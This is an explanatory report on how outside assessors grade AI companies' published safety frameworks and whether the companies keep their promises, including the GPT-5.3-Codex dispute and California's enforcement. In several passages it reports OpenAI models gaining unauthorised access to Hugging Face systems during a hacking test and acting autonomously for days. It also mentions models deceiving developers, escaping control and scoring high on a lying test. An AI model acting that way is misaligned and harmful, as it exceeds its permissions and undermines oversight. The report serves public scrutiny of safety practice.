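The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best passage any company had written on each criterion. Suppose there were only two companies and three equally weighted criteria:

| Criterion | Company A | Company B | Best mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a yearly outside audit | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| States which test result triggers a safeguard | 0% | 75% | 75% |
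| Looks for unknown risks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Either company could double its score by copying the other, but it would still score well below 100% because neither could learn from the other how to look for unknown risks.

The real ceiling of 54% is three times the median. This gap is useful evidence against a company that calls a stronger commitment impractical, since a competitor may already have made it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the company that scored best was not one of the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leading in model capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI).

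The ceiling probably overstates what a leading developer could easily promise. A company with weaker models may be more willing to make bold promises because it doesn't expect to have to act on them. The highest of twelve marks is also likely to be a generous one. If all twelve companies had published the same vague sentence, and the graders were equally likely to give it 25% or 50%, the average would be about 37.5%. The ceiling would almost certainly be 50%, even though no company's sentence was better than the others.

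### What almost every framework lacks

Stelling and colleagues found three weaknesses across the industry:

- Companies don't commit to looking for dangers they haven't thought of. Nine of the twelve scored zero on this and the others scored no more than 10%. Most frameworks deal with a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Researchers already have methods for looking beyond such a list, including open-ended red teaming, in which testers search a model for any harmful behaviour.
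- Companies don't say how much risk they would accept. All scored below 25%. A complete answer would combine a probability with a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped.
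- Companies have few concrete plans for a model that escapes their control. The median score for these measures was 6%. Most of what the frameworks offer is a direction for research, which might produce a safeguard but isn't one yet.

All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, so evaluators such as METR have to negotiate the right to publish in each contract. No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its filters succeed. Without such a standard, a reader who learns that a company's filters miss 2% of dangerous requests can't tell whether the company has met its own goal.

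### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The fourth and most recent edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Published frameworks are one of those domains, with four indicators.

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Each expert graded only the domains in their area of expertise and could weight the indicators as they chose. The institute then averaged the grades. The table compares the results for frameworks with those from the institute's previous edition, in December 2025, and with SaferAI's scores.

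| Company | Has its own framework? | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C | 20% |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | Yes | D+ | D | 16% |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | D- | Not scored |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | Not scored |
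| Mistral | No | Not graded | F | Not scored |

Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework as the most detailed, credited Google DeepMind for tying its thresholds to recognised levels of security, and liked Meta's analysis of how disasters might happen. They also had serious complaints. Companies rarely put numbers on their capability thresholds, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Several companies make their safeguards depend on what competitors do, which could lead all of them to lower their standards.

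Reviewers also found that few people outside a company's top leadership have clear power to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews risk. Reviewers couldn't find a clear decision-maker in Google DeepMind's framework, or any role for Meta's board in release decisions. xAI's framework names no one with the authority to decide. One reviewer thought this made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

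The harshest comment concerned Anthropic, which had promised to pause development regardless of what its competitors did, then withdrew the promise. One reviewer thought this had undermined frameworks across the industry, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with such retreats. Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose in the same edition. Other reviewers may have given more weight to its new risk reports and outside reviews, or the panel's one new member may have been more generous. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. An average of B- might mean that three experts all chose B-, or that they chose A, B- and C-.

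### Why did Anthropic get both 34% and a B-?

The two assessments graded different documents. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. By July 2026, the Index reviewers had version 3.2, Anthropic's answers to a survey, and a separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law. But this difference can't explain much of the gap. In December 2025, while version 2.2 was still in force, the Index gave Anthropic a C+, only one step lower than in July 2026.

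OpenAI's scores are more directly comparable, because both assessors used the April 2025 version of its framework. One gave it 33% and the other a C+.

Most of the difference comes from what the marks mean. On SaferAI's scale, a framework that gave decent information on every criterion, with important gaps, would get only 50%, so 34% isn't equivalent to a failing grade in an American school. SaferAI also averages in a zero for everything a company leaves out, including practices no AI company has adopted. An Index reviewer instead forms an overall impression and can decide that a missing item isn't very important.

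The Index describes a B framework as robust, with defined thresholds, oversight and only minor gaps. A C framework covers the basics but lacks clear thresholds or detail about governance. Anthropic's B- looks a little generous by the Index's own standard, since the Future of Life Institute urges the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. SaferAI's score of 34% looks harsh mainly when read as an exam mark.

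Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. On a scale where an A is worth 4, OpenAI's overall score across all six domains fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions, which lowered its grade from C+ to C.

### Are the two assessments independent?

SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's Index are only partly independent. The Index uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its four framework indicators, and SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind its ratings. If SaferAI overlooked a promise in a framework, the Index reviewers might have missed it too. Both report that thresholds are vague and independent oversight is weak, but this shouldn't be counted as two separate findings.

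The grades themselves are more independent, because SaferAI had no say in them. The Index ranked the five companies that both assessed in the same order as SaferAI had, except that Meta and Google DeepMind changed places. Stelling and colleagues attribute this kind of disagreement to their own narrower focus, since other assessors also count safety research and system cards. That may explain the overall grades in the Index, but Google DeepMind also scored higher than Meta in the part that covers only frameworks, so the reviewers seem to have valued similar promises differently.

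They differ on OpenAI's governance too. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight because a board committee can reverse decisions made by the company's leaders. The Index reviewers emphasised that those leaders can override the advisers below them. Both descriptions are accurate, but the board is a strong check on the leaders only if it would use its power, and neither assessor could learn from the framework whether it would.

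The ranking of the companies is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them, and neither assessment shows how much safer a company with a C is than one with a D.

### Grading a framework that doesn't exist

Four of the nine companies in the Index have no framework of their own. SaferAI left such companies out of its ranking, which avoids grading frameworks that don't exist but also spares those companies a bad score. Mistral and Z.ai promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks and didn't, so they aren't ranked, while Cohere published one and came last.

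The Index avoids that problem but doesn't always follow its own grading scale. It defines an F as having no credible framework, so all four companies should have received one. Instead, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, one step below xAI, which has a framework. Reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams, which are worth having but aren't published commitments. Z.ai, for example, told the institute that its Safety Center had more than ten technical staff.

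The evidence sheets for these companies contain general pledges instead. The three Chinese companies had signed a set of safety commitments from a Chinese state research institute, and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments. One reviewer dismissed such pledges as "generic". They describe what a framework ought to do, so counting them gives companies credit for a commitment rather than for a framework.

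Chinese companies are harder to compare because they may rely on government rules where an American company writes its own policy. The institute gave reviewers a summary of those rules so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American practices. That makes sense for grading a company's overall safety, but in a comparison of frameworks alone, "none published" would be clearer than a letter grade.

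### Do the scores measure text or practice?

Ratings of the frameworks mostly measure their text. Stelling and colleagues stopped counting research papers as evidence because a paper may describe something a company did once and then abandoned. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but its framework didn't mention the practice, so the researchers couldn't tell whether to credit it.

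A company can therefore gain marks by describing ordinary precautions in detail. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, partly because it spent nearly three pages on them and named its encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI got 40% and Meta got 10%. Amazon's higher score means that it has told readers more about how it tries to protect its models, not that they are harder to steal than Anthropic's. Other companies may withhold some of these details for good security reasons.

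Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that careful companies may write little, and that careless ones may promise a lot and not deliver. A company can also earn points under their criteria for having a process, even if it works badly. For example, it could score well for defining a capability threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. The researchers believe a low score still indicates inadequate risk management if one takes the framework at face value, but they can't tell how far the company's practice differs from it.

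Some of the Index's other domains cover what companies do in practice, including the risk assessments they have carried out. Of the five companies with frameworks, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored lower on these assessments than on their frameworks, OpenAI scored the same and Google DeepMind scored higher. But the Future of Life Institute relies on public information and companies' answers to its survey, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It didn't try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little.

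Ratings and the law may now give companies opposite incentives. A rater gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may", but California can fine a company for breaking a promise in the framework it is legally required to publish. A cautious lawyer might therefore choose "may" and accept a lower score. Scores could then fall without any change in how companies behave. They could also rise without any change in behavior if companies make bold promises in voluntary policies, which carry much less legal risk.

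Companies have said little in public about the details. When the Index came out in December 2025, Google DeepMind told reporters that it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). xAI sent an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". OpenAI said it shared its frameworks and evaluations to help raise industry standards, The American Bazaar reported. In these replies, no company disputed a particular grade or explained a missing threshold. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey for the 2026 edition. xAI didn't, for the first time since the Index began.

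### Is it fair to compare AI with nuclear power?

Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in an industry that has had only a few years to develop its methods. They use it anyway to show how far AI companies are from what would be standard in high-risk industries, because regulators, investors and civil society may expect frameworks to offer similar assurance. They also point out that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents. AI companies may not be able to do the same, because some AI disasters could be irreversible and a model's abilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist.

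The comparison seems fair for governance, because a company needs no new science to appoint a senior risk officer, set up a risk committee or have internal auditors check its work. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail, only G42 had a formal risk committee of managers, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 12% and 15% on governance overall, below the median. They may have stronger arrangements than their frameworks describe, in which case they could fix the problem by describing them.

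It is harder to defend for measuring risk. If a company promised to keep the chance of its model causing a thousand deaths below 1 in 10,000 a year, it would earn a better score for stating how much risk it accepts. But nobody could currently show whether the true chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, so the number might make the company look more rigorous than it is. Nuclear engineers can start from decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no one has such records for a new AI model.

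SaferAI's results fit this distinction. Governance has the highest peer ceiling, 75%, so good examples exist and most companies haven't copied them. Judging risk has the lowest, 39%, perhaps because, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, nobody yet knows how to do it well. A low score for governance is therefore a stronger criticism of a company than an equally low score for judging risk.

The limits of current measurements don't excuse saying nothing about acceptable risk. A company decides how much risk to accept every time it releases a model, whether or not it writes the amount down. Until better measurements exist, it could describe outcomes it would not accept and the evidence that would make it stop. Meta scored 75% on the criterion for describing unacceptable outcomes in words, because it lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent for each kind of danger.

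### Frameworks written for the law

Some companies now have two frameworks. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The website TensorFeed reports that OpenAI similarly added a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework in May 2026. The distinction matters because California's penalties for breaking a framework apply to the one published to comply with the law.

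Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy differ in substance, so a reader needs both for the whole picture. According to the Future of Life Institute, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy leaves out. It also starts from a much lower level of harm, close to the one in California's law, whereas the voluntary policy focuses on extremes such as threats to human survival. But the compliance framework mainly covers models that Anthropic has released, with separate procedures for some internal uses still in development.

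Neither main assessment grades these legal documents separately. SaferAI left out Anthropic's because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive, and the Index reviewers considered both of Anthropic's documents together. For OpenAI, the Index's evidence sheet lists only the Preparedness Framework. If TensorFeed is right, OpenAI's C+ may therefore not reflect the framework that California can enforce.

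Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law itself, SB 53, with ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. Its main criticism was that the law secures "disclosure of intent" when it should require companies to demonstrate what they can do and let someone verify it. SaferAI's results support that criticism, because a company can disclose its intentions and still leave them very vague.

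The EU Code of Practice is more demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, include open-ended tests that could reveal unexpected behaviour, and give someone the job of assuring the board that the process works. These requirements are close to what SaferAI found missing. It is unclear from the public documents whether companies that signed have given the EU's AI Office fuller frameworks than the public has seen or are falling short of the Code.

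### What can an outsider predict from a framework?

An outsider can learn from a framework which dangers a company will probably test for, and sometimes when. Naver, for example, says it will evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. If four months pass without a test, Naver has broken its promise. Most companies don't commit to a regular schedule, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for this.

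Outsiders can also learn what would concern a company. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a generation took ten months in 2024, the threshold would be two months. This is unusually specific, but outsiders would need OpenAI's internal records to know whether the threshold had been reached.

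It is much harder to predict how a company will respond to a bad test result. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's 2025 summer edition complained that companies usually leave out the reasoning that links a test to the risk it is supposed to measure. The wording of the promises adds to the uncertainty. Google DeepMind says it will release a model only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". An outsider can predict that someone at the company will approve the release, but not who, or how much risk that person would tolerate. xAI says that if the risks are serious enough, it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which also allows it to leave the system running.

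The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* tries to work out whether companies met their own security standards. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but didn't say which attackers it could keep out, so the essay offers only a guess. Google DeepMind named a specific security level. The essay finds that claim credible, even though the company gave no evidence for it, and argues that the level is too low. The clearer statement let an outsider criticise the company's decision instead of having to guess what it was.

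Companies could be more predictable while keeping some flexibility. For instance, xAI could promise that a named executive will suspend a model within 24 hours of confirming that its weapons filters have failed, unless the board votes to keep it running and publishes its reasons.

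## Do companies keep to what they publish?

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. Within a week, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own risk framework. The accusation led to the first public dispute under California's SB 53, a five-week-old law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

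### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The company wasn't sure the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out. For models rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for safeguards against misuse by customers and against misalignment, where the model deceives the company or works against it. The Midas Project said OpenAI had gone ahead without the safeguards against misalignment.

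| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Framework, list of required safeguards | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Framework, description of the risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk |
| System card, February 2026 | The safeguards are needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

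Long-range autonomy means, roughly, that a model can carry out a long attack without a human directing it. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had recently realised that its framework's wording was ambiguous, explained what it had meant, and promised to clarify the wording in future versions. It had no evidence that the model had this kind of autonomy, so in its view the rule didn't apply. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

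The critics have the better reading. The framework lists the safeguards without any condition and mentions autonomy only where it explains the danger. Elsewhere it suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with any High ability, so the separate line for cybersecurity would add almost nothing on OpenAI's reading. Still, OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, because the phrase about autonomy is right next to the requirement, and an outside summary of the new framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said only that High cyber ability "probably" triggers these safeguards.

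Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged having no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. US government testers, whose findings appear in the same system card, saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. That falls short of running an attack alone, but it makes the question serious. OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber ability because it couldn't rule it out, but did not make the same assumption about autonomy, which it couldn't measure well.

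OpenAI could have avoided the dispute easily. Its framework allows the company to argue that a model is safe from misalignment because the model lacks autonomy, so OpenAI could have written up its evidence in a formal safeguards report. It could also have amended the disputed line before the release and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published the rule, the model's rating and an admission that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a safeguards report. The monitoring would fall short, according to the system card, because it checks activity only after the fact. A company that left out such an admission would have been much harder to accuse.

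The dispute then stayed open because the rule was ambiguous. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that no independent body resolves such questions before a release. After a release, only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53.

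It may also matter which document the law binds OpenAI to. OpenAI now names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law, and that document doesn't contain the disputed rule. If the website TensorFeed is right that this document dates from May 2026, the Preparedness Framework was probably binding in February. A similar release today might break only a voluntary promise.

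### What has California enforced?

In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Since then there has been no public sign of any action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The office has acted on a later and more serious incident. In July 2026, two OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking ability. By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

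California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The claims are public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), which mentions neither SB 53 nor the February dispute. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and promised to spend more on safeguards.

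The state's case therefore seems to rest on older, more general law. That law may well be enough to punish a company after an incident, but it won't settle how clear a published promise has to be before a company can be said to have broken it, which is the question GPT-5.3-Codex raised.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI promises in its framework to "halt further development" of a model whose hacking ability reaches Critical, the level above High, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. After the July incident, several safety experts said the models involved seemed to have reached Critical, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. OpenAI did not directly answer whether they had.

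Vague wording was a problem again. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models at Critical. But he pointed out that one part of the definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws in this incident might not have been severe enough. He also asked where the misalignment safeguards were now, since the models had reportedly worked alone for days. That autonomy would make OpenAI's February defence hard to use again, although it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, was capable of the same.

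In August OpenAI said that Astra, a different model then in development, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates this judgement to 7 August. OpenAI had paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Work on Astra had to move to more secure systems, and much of it remained paused. The company also admitted that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. The expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

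These expensive steps suggest that the framework has some influence on what OpenAI does. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise. Some work on Astra continued under the new controls, which would be allowed if those controls met a Critical standard, but OpenAI didn't say that they did. OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it had not yet done so by 18 August.

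### The White House commitments

The only broad study of whether AI companies keep their word covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made at the White House's urging in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. These cover matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them from evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

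The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, of 16 |
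|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses the models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Cover all the listed risks when testing | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described its models' abilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell them. The study can't separate promises that changed a company's behaviour from promises to do what it already planned. The 92% average for labelling AI-generated images and sound is even less informative, because companies that made no such products got full marks.

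A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments either. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and some had good security reasons for saying little about how they protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to monitor them. They recommend that companies report what they have done on each commitment six months after making it.

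More precise promises make breaches easier to see. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Anyone could see that this exceeded the limit, but xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later xAI model scored 49%. It may really have been more honest, but a company can also adjust a model until it just passes a known test.

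Google's framework has a softer rule, which requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6% on one reasoning test. Google said Deep Think was running on an older model, Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had done further tests and found the update safe. A week after the update, it published a report on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on this model. If so, people had used the new model for a week without a published risk assessment.

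### Do companies promise less when promises count?

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened or moved important commitments and given reasons for doing so.

| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework | The risk doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, and other policies cover it |
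| April 2025 | OpenAI makes long-range autonomy a subject for research, with no thresholds of its own | It doesn't yet understand the threat well enough |
| December 2025 | Anthropic writes a separate framework for legal compliance | Its voluntary policy should describe best practice, even where that differs from the law |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause if it can't make a model safe enough | Pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead |

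Competition best explains the last change, because Anthropic itself gives that reason. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Mowshowitz, the new policy firmly commits Anthropic to a strong safety case only when it has a significant lead. OpenAI's framework similarly lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

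Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's old policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, since the opposite finding could force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think the company gave in to this pressure. But his argument is serious, because a strict promise gives a company a reason to misjudge the test that would trigger it. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's risk reports should be more candid now that a bad finding no longer stops a release automatically. The August 2026 report fits that prediction, since it raised one risk rating and disclosed a long failure of the company's filters. However, readers who learn about a danger now have no assurance that the company will stop.

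Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer covers cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google both still test for. Learning doesn't easily explain this change. Mowshowitz suggests Anthropic's models would exceed any threshold it set. That would be a reason to choose a better threshold or describe the safeguards rather than leave the subject out.

Legal caution is a poor explanation for most of these changes. OpenAI revised its framework five months before California passed SB 53. Anthropic had already put its legal obligations in another document when it dropped its promise to pause.

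Caution helps explain why there are two documents. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it said that its voluntary policy could go beyond what the law requires. Gallagher calls the compliance framework much thinner, because it defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards at each level. Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, since a company may want to try stricter rules without risking a fine each time one fails. But as a result, the most detailed promises are in the voluntary policy, which is harder for the state to enforce.

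OpenAI's two documents allow a closer comparison, because they define the highest level of hacking ability in almost the same words. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will halt development at that level. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it says it will apply "appropriate" safeguards and won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. One would expect this difference if liability made companies promise less. However, the governance framework is also a public summary of a fuller document for the EU, so OpenAI may have made firmer promises that the public can't see.

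Anthropic argued in the same announcement that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly". Two months later it openly abandoned its best-known one. The law played no part in this, but people noticed because the commitment had been published, and TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. A company that had never promised to pause would have avoided that coverage.

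Anthropic also added commitments when it dropped its promise to pause. It promised regular risk reports, and said its board and its oversight trust would have to explicitly approve a report if the decision to go ahead relied heavily on comparisons with competitors. Procedural promises like these are easier to keep than a promise to stop, and easier for an outsider to check.

### Who would notice a broken promise?

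SB 53 doesn't provide for routine checks on whether companies follow their frameworks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so only flagrant breaches are likely to come to light. ARI adds that a company could lawfully state in its published framework that it does essentially nothing about these risks, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

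Defenders of the law can point to four checks. Each has a gap:

- **Whistleblowers** can see internal records, and the law protects some of them. But they need to know that a rule applies, and a rule as unclear as OpenAI's gives them little to report.
- **Watchdogs** are quick, as the Midas Project showed in February. They can catch only the breaches that are visible in public documents.
- **Penalties for false statements** could apply to a company that dishonestly claimed to follow even its voluntary policy. They don't stop it from changing the policy, and the $1 million maximum means little to a company that Gallagher says investors value at $730 billion.
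- **Audits**, which Illinois will require from 2028, would close the largest gap. But Gallagher warns that a company will easily pass an audit against a framework it has written to be easy to follow.

Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy, has defended SB 53's lack of detailed standards, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best ones. He is probably right about the technical details, but lawmakers can require a company to state clearly which rules apply to which models without knowing the best test for long-range autonomy. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to add rules to the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

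### What officials had to ask for

The aftermath of the Hugging Face incident shows how much evidence stays inside a company. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI. None of the 15 states has a law like SB 53, so they cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They relied on facts already in the public record and asked the company to preserve everything relevant, including:

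- internal reviews of the incident, and records of how OpenAI discovered it;
- any earlier cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to a system;
- the policies and procedures that were supposed to keep its tests safe;
- complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards for testing;
- material relating to any staff who were involved or knew about these matters.

OpenAI's frameworks cover some of this in general terms. OpenAI says in them that it tests its models in restricted environments and investigates incidents, but only internal records could show whether staff did so properly on a particular day. The complaints and recommendations matter most for deciding whether OpenAI ignored a known danger, and no state law requires a company to publish them. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop this type of hacking test until it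 could show it had the tests under control.

California was better placed in theory, because SB 53 entitles its emergency office to confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Bonta still needed a subpoena to question OpenAI about the incidents. The day after Bonta announced the subpoena, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had already published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. When Bonta sued in November, his office said the full scope of the problem was still unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.
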